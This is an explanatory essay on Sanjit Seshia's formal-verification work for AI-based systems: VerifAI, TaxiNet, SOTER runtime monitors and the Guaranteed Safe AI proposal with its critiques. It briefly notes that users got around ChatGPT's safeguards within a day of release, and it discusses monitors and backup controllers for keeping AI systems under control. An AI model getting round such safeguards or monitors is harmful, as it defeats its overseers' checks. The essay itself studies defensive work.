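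In another experiment they started from a single failure, an image of one car that the network reported as three. They varied one feature of the scene at a time and found that the car's distance and the camera angle mattered. Based on this, they replaced a tenth of the training set with varied images of close cars, which raised precision from 82.9% to 87.4% but lowered recall, the share of real cars the network finds, by about one point. Replacing a tenth with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failing image instead lowered precision to 78.7%.

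A longer version, *Scenic* (2020), extended the language from still scenes to the behaviour of cars and pedestrians over time.

### VerifAI

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) described VerifAI, a toolkit that uses such programs to look for failures. The user supplies the system, a Scenic program or a list of parameter ranges, and a requirement the whole system must meet. VerifAI picks a situation, runs it in the simulator and scores how close the run came to breaking the requirement, as the falsifiers for car controllers had done. Some of its search methods use the scores to choose the next situation. VerifAI records the failures in a table, which engineers can search for patterns or use to generate new training data.

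The search varies features such as the time of day or a car's colour and position, and the simulator produces the pixels. This search space is much smaller than the set of all images. Counterexamples found this way are also situations someone might meet on a road, whereas an attack that alters individual pixels may produce an image no camera would record.

In one test, a simulated car had to change lanes to avoid a broken-down car behind some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the controller began the lane change at 15 m. VerifAI found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the simulated car changed lanes too late and hit it. System-level testing is meant to find detection errors like this one, which lead to a crash.

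### Boeing's taxiing system

Boeing had built an experimental system called TaxiNet that steers an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing feeds a neural network, which estimates the plane's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. A hand-written controller steers the plane. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the taxiing system in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing gave the Berkeley team the system without saying which images it had used for training, so the team didn't know where the gaps were. They varied the plane's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, and let each run last 30 seconds. Because they let the plane start up to 8 m off the line, they had to weaken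 the requirement to give the plane ten seconds to get within 1.5 m of the line, after which it had to stay there.

In over 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. The team then looked for causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and about 1,450 m down the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though it did very well at noon. The team noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon trouble disappeared.

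They also gave the controller the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. It then met the requirement in every failing case they retested, so the network was at fault. They retrained it on new images, keeping the training set the same size:

| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample from the test scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
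| Evenly spread sample | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images near the crossing and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions elsewhere. Adding failures to an existing training set didn't help either. Enlarging the random sample by a fifth with ordinary images raised the success rate from 82% to 85%. Adding images from a distribution of failures that VerifAI had learned left the rate at 82%, and adding images of the crossing lowered it to 73%.

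The improvement was all in simulation, and part of it must come from training the new networks on much the same distribution of conditions that the tests used. Fremont and colleagues say a 14% failure rate is "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", though TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing didn't intend to deploy. The researchers found failures and made them less frequent, but did not prove that they had eliminated any kind of failure.

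### From simulation to a test track

Simulated failures are useful only if they help predict how the real car will behave. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do, working with the motoring association AAA of Northern California, Nevada and Utah and the electronics company LG. They used a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and built a detailed digital copy of part of a test facility in Concord, California.

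In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates partway. Scenic varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they stopped. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% broke the safety rule. The team picked seven cases to repeat on the track with a pedestrian dummy: two that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but lay close to failures, and two that were comfortably safe. They made 23 runs in all.

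| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Passed, close to failures | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five, the car hit the dummy. So simulation was a good guide to which tests were worth running, which matters because setting up the track alone takes eight people half a day. But eight runs of two cases are too few to estimate precisely how often simulated failures recur. Even if the runs were independent, a standard 95% interval would range from about 25% to 90%.

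Simulation was much worse at predicting individual runs. In one case the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, when the simulator had predicted 5.85 m. In another, the minimum distance ranged from about 3 to 14 m over five runs. When the team simulated several track runs again using the recorded timings, the paths still differed too much to carry a guarantee over from the simulator to the real car.

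Fremont and colleagues attributed the collision, one of the six unsafe runs, to the software failing to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, the planning software kept switching between yielding and going ahead. Testing the pedestrian detector alone would have missed most of these failures, which is good evidence for testing the whole car.

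The study also shows that even a simple system-level rule is hard to get right. The team required the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay above 2.5 m. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre but its side is only 0.95 m away, so a pedestrian beside the car can break the rule without being in much danger. The run with the collision had a minimum distance of 2.06 m, while another run got down to 1.58 m without a collision. A falsifier that searches for the lowest score would have ranked the run without a collision as worse. The team planned to measure the distance between surfaces instead.

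### SOTER

Even if testing misses some failures, a system can monitor itself for problems while it runs. Ankush Desai, then at Berkeley, developed a framework for this with Seshia and others. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes modules that each have an unverified advanced controller that performs well, a slower safe controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches control between them. This builds on an older design called Simplex. SOTER adds a provably safe way to return control to the advanced controller and lets engineers combine several modules in one system.

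The monitor runs at a fixed interval Δ and checks whether any sequence of commands could take the system out of its safe region within 2Δ. If so, it switches to the safe controller. It switches back once the system is in a smaller region from which no sequence of commands could take it out of the safe region within 2Δ.

The monitor has to look two intervals ahead because one interval can pass before its next check and another before the safe controller acts. Suppose the car from before has a top speed of 20 m/s and needs 25 m to stop, and Δ is 0.1 seconds, so the car covers at most 2 m per interval. If the monitor looked only one interval ahead, it would do nothing at a gap of 27.1 m. The gap could then be 25.1 m at the next check and 23.1 m by the time the brakes came on, which is too short. Looking two intervals ahead, the monitor switches at any gap under 29 m, so the brakes always come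 on with at least 25 m left.

Desai and colleagues proved that a system that starts in its safe region stays there if the safe controller can keep it there and the timing conditions hold. They didn't need to prove anything about the advanced controller, which can be a neural network, as long as they knew the full set of commands it could issue. Unlike the results from Scenic and VerifAI, this is a proof, but it depends on its assumptions. They applied the method to a surveillance drone, with separate modules for planning, flying and battery safety, and tested it in simulation and on actual drones, including with bugs deliberately put into the advanced controller. Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues later moved the method to the widely used Robot Operating System in *SOTER on ROS* (2020) and simulated a team of surveillance robots. Desai, by then at Amazon, was a co-author.

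In the drone study, the obstacles didn't move, the software had a map of them, there was no wind, and the group assumed that errors in the drone's position estimates stayed within known bounds. A car in traffic has no such map and has to rely partly on a neural network to find obstacles. If the network misses one, the monitor uses the wrong gap and may leave the advanced controller in control of the car.

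## AI safety proposals and present roles, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Seshia and sixteen co-authors, including the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). They proposed that powerful AI systems should meet safety standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and called the approach "guaranteed safe AI". David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Joar Skalse, of Oxford, led the drafting. Seshia was one of six "core authors", and Clark Barrett, who shared the CAV Award with him, also contributed.

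They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in such systems. Testers may miss a serious failure, and their results hold only while conditions stay the same. A self-driving car's million safe miles become weaker evidence once other drivers learn they can cut in front of it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

### World model, specification, verifier

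A guaranteed safe AI system has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

The world model takes the place of an ordinary verifier's environment model, but it is much broader, since it has to cover every effect of the AI that matters to the specification, possibly including how people will react. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the AI itself to be a black box, built by any method, and allow the verifier to check its outputs one at a time. An operator could check a plan for running a power grid without knowing how the AI produced it. This resembles the sketching compiler, where an untrusted proposer could suggest anything because a verifier checked every suggestion.

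The guarantee can be a probability, and it can allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof covers n steps. The system should then meet its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in ten thousand, the formula gives 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 and 37% for 10,000. Partly for this reason, the paper suggests deploying an AI for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier clears it again. The result is only as reliable as the value of ε, which is itself an estimate of how far to trust the model.

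Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none; the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few tractable properties | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
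| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: a tool that chooses new tests based on earlier responses | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They want a verifier at level 8 or above, which must at least measure how much of the space of possibilities it has not covered. By these definitions, VerifAI's falsifiers would be at about level 4. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure. SOTER's theorem would reach that level, but only relative to its model of a drone among fixed obstacles.

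The grading of world models is less convincing. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models at level 4 or 5 and cite the Berkeley work on aircraft and self-driving cars among their examples. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Nobody had proved this for the simulators in those studies, and in tests on the Concord track, the simulator had predicted individual runs poorly.

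### Seshia's part in the proposal

The paper lists Verified AI among the central examples of the approach and places it on all three scales. It adopts Seshia's argument for specifying the whole car instead of its pedestrian detector. It also takes from him the idea of splitting a proof about a system into smaller proofs about its components. This is difficult when a component such as a detector has no specification of its own, so his group has worked on automatically inferring what each component must guarantee to the others.

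Seshia's influence is clearest in the paper's example of a self-driving car. The specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, so that avoiding a pedestrian can outrank staying in lane. Scenic is one way to write the world model. Monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold on the road, and if they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core safety rules.

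Other parts of the paper go well beyond his Verified AI work. It cites experts who fear that AI more intelligent than people could permanently disempower humanity. It also says that developers should bear the burden of proving safety when the risk is above some threshold. Proofs that rival parties can check, it adds, might help them reach agreements, as inspections did for nuclear treaties. Seshia is a co-author, but the paper credits its origin largely to Bengio, Russell, Dalrymple and Max Tegmark of MIT, who discovered at the Bletchley summit on AI safety how similar their plans were.

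Seshia made few public statements of his own in these years, and they were mainly about engineering. In the keynote abstract *Full-Stack AI-Enabled Formal Methods*, Seshia (2025) describes how machine learning can help at every stage of formal methods, from speeding up solvers to turning plain English into formal models. He presents this as a continuation of more than twenty years of work on UCLID and its successor UCLID5, and argues that his theory of learning from oracles already covers the use of language models. The abstract is about the dependability and security of computing infrastructure, and doesn't mention guaranteed safe AI or catastrophic risk.

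### Objections to the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected to several such proposals in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk he gave in a personal capacity. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used Python testing library, and likes formal verification, but he thinks people claim too much for it.

He argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers doesn't help, because rounding errors can change what the model does. This is a strong objection to verifying the network itself, but guaranteed safe AI can check the network's outputs instead. Some researchers still hope to verify large models directly. Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, announced a talk by Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois on efficient verification methods for such models.

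His objection to the three-part design is harder to answer. Even if a developer proves that an AI is safe relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He says of the problem that "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why they do or don't expect it to.

One of the paper's co-authors published a reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but not on behalf of Seshia or the other signatories. The reply concedes that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If the temperature does stay below 50, a proof that the system is safe at every temperature in that range applies to the real system. A monitor can detect readings that contradict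 the model and switch to a more cautious controller. The reply adds that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down for others to inspect.

I think this reply works for temperatures better than for traffic.

Seshia and his co-authors had already faced this problem when modeling rush-hour driving. The model has to allow a wide enough range of behavior to be accurate, but restrict it enough to make a proof possible.

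Hatfield-Dodds also raised DNA synthesis, which has the same difficulty. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, another core author, had proposed machines that provably can't make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The reply suggests a cruder test, which would model every protein in a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. According to the reply, this test would also block some useful gene therapies and is too hard for current technology. Even if it worked, it would rule out only infection, and a toxin can do harm without infecting anyone.

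### Objections about the physical world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that if it were remotely practical to prove that a drone can't crash, several such proofs should already exist, because they would be worth a great deal of money. The proofs engineers do have cover less than people may think. The guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, covered its software but not the landing or a defective transistor in the computer.

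He also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions of a physical system in enough detail. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that such detail matters for predicting exactly what will happen, but often not for showing that some quantity stays below a limit. Its example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The example shows that a simple model can be useful, but not that it can prove a quantity stays below a limit. As the reply acknowledges, the approximation has no certified limit on its error, and a robot that loses a point does no harm.

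Dickson accuses the proposal's supporters of promising failure rates of zero, which is unfair to the joint paper, whose definition allows a bound on the probability of failure. His doubts about hardware are better founded, because a proof describes a design, and a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine matches that design or has a hidden back door. The remedy proposed in the reply is cryptographic authentication on tamper-resistant hardware, which must itself be secured. In August 2024, Seshia took part in a workshop on hardware mechanisms for verifying AI development.

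The reply also describes guaranteed safe AI as a poor fit for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation, and a better fit for power grids, supply chains and software security. Securing software would be valuable even if none of the physical applications worked out. By the end of 2025, the field's newsletter, *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), had explicitly turned towards AI security.

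### Cheaper proofs

Proofs about software used to take scarce experts a long time, which helps explain why so few proofs exist. AI is making them much easier to produce. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that success rates for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. For "vericoding", in which an AI writes a program together with a proof that it is correct, he gave success rates of 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those figures are a year old, and the rates are probably higher now.

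A small program can check each step of a proof written by an AI, so it doesn't matter much whether anyone trusts the AI. Tegmark put the length of such a checker at 300 lines of Python. A person has to trust the checker and understand the statement it has checked, but needn't follow the proof.

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but says the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling the world and writing the specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* expects AI assistants to speed up that work too, by suggesting pieces of a model and generating surprising cases for experts to consider. They may well do so, but no program can reject every false model of the world the way a proof checker rejects every invalid proof. People would still have to compare the model with data and use their judgement.

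A machine that is good at mathematics isn't necessarily good at verification, even of ordinary software. CSLib (2026), a project to build a shared library of computer science in Lean, warns of "a big difference between writing Lean proofs and reasoning about code". Its goals include formalizing the theory of computing and collecting verified programs.

### ScenicProver

Seshia's recent work includes *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a tool that can use proofs that are easy to produce. It combines proofs, simulations and assumptions about a system's components into one claim about the whole system. Eric Vin, Kyle Miller and Daniel Fremont are at UC Santa Cruz, Lucy Horowitz and Seshia are at Berkeley, and Inigo Incer is at the University of Michigan.

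The engineer gives each component a contract, which specifies the behaviour the component guarantees under certain assumptions. The evidence for a contract can be a proof in Lean, a set of simulated runs, or an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. Each piece of evidence comes with a probability that the contract holds and a level of confidence in that probability.

To combine two contracts, the tool assumes the worst about how their failures overlap. If one holds with probability at least p₁ and the other with at least p₂, both hold with probability at least

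p₁ + p₂ − 1

The confidence levels multiply, so results at 99% and 96% confidence give a combined result at about 95%, and two results at 99.9% give about 99.8%. This requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, which the tool assumes.

Their first example is an emergency braking system that measures distance with a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy in clear weather. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the middle of the three readings, so if the radar and the laser are both accurate, the result is too, whatever the camera reads. Suppose the true distance is 30 m, the radar reads 29.5 and the laser 30.8. If the camera reads 80, the middle value is 30.8, and if it reads 5, the middle value is 29.5.

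Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean, so they didn't have to simulate the 35% of situations in which both manufacturers' guarantees apply and could use all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could say that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the system as a whole for the same time. The new method had passed 91.55% within 15 minutes.

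A second example has a drone flying along a wall in the wind. Here the proofs and assumptions covered 53% of the situations:

| Simulation time | Testing the whole drone | With proofs and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | below 99.61% | 99.64% |
| 8 hours | 99.61% | 99.81% |

If n simulated runs all pass, the failure rate is at most about 6.9/n, with 99.9% confidence. Skipping 53% of the situations lets the same computer time cover about 2.1 times as many, which should lower this limit from 0.39% to about 0.18%, close to the reported 0.19%.

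The two examples were about equally complex. The team wrote all the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand, which took significant time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generated the theorem statements from the contracts, and Lean checked the proofs, so a mistake by the AI couldn't produce a false guarantee.

In the braking example, the team assumed a 99% probability that the brakes would slow the car as expected, so the final figure could never exceed 99%, however long they ran the simulations. The sensors were also simulated. Each one added an error to the simulator's true distance, and for the "machine learning-based" camera this error was a little random noise. The study shows that the method of combining evidence works, but it doesn't test the method on a neural network that fails in unexpected ways. The guarantee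 also applies only to the simulated system. Vin and colleagues leave to future work the gap between simulation and reality that was evident on the Concord track.

### Translating C into Rust

Old programs in C contain many memory errors that attackers can exploit, and Rust's compiler rules out most of them. Dalrymple and colleagues use translation from C to Rust as their first example of guaranteed safe AI. A language model writes the Rust program, and the specification requires it to behave like the original and be free of certain classes of security flaw. The world model, which is much smaller than for a car, describes which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.

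In translation, the original program supplies much of the specification, as the obfuscated malware did in Seshia's 2010 work on synthesis. The problem is still hard because the two programs may have very different structures, and it isn't always clear which behaviour of the original the translation should keep. Seshia and colleagues at Berkeley have worked on this with Syzygy, a system that uses language models to translate programs and tests to check the results. Tests give weaker assurance than the equivalence proof called for in the joint paper.

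### Posts and honours

Seshia remains at Berkeley, where he holds the Cadence Founders Chair. According to IIT Bombay, he has held visiting appointments there and at MIT, Stanford and Microsoft Research, led several large multi-university projects, and co-chaired major international conferences. He co-founded an automotive startup. Companies have used his group's technology in chip design, cloud computing, engines and autonomous vehicles.

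An online bibliography, *Sanjit A. Seshia*, lists at least 301 papers from 1999 to 2024. His more recent honours include IIT Bombay's Distinguished Alumnus Award, which he had received by his 2025 keynote, and a mid-career award from the IEEE's technical committee on cyber-physical systems. He has also won the Donald O. Pederson Award for the best paper in the IEEE's journal on computer-aided design.
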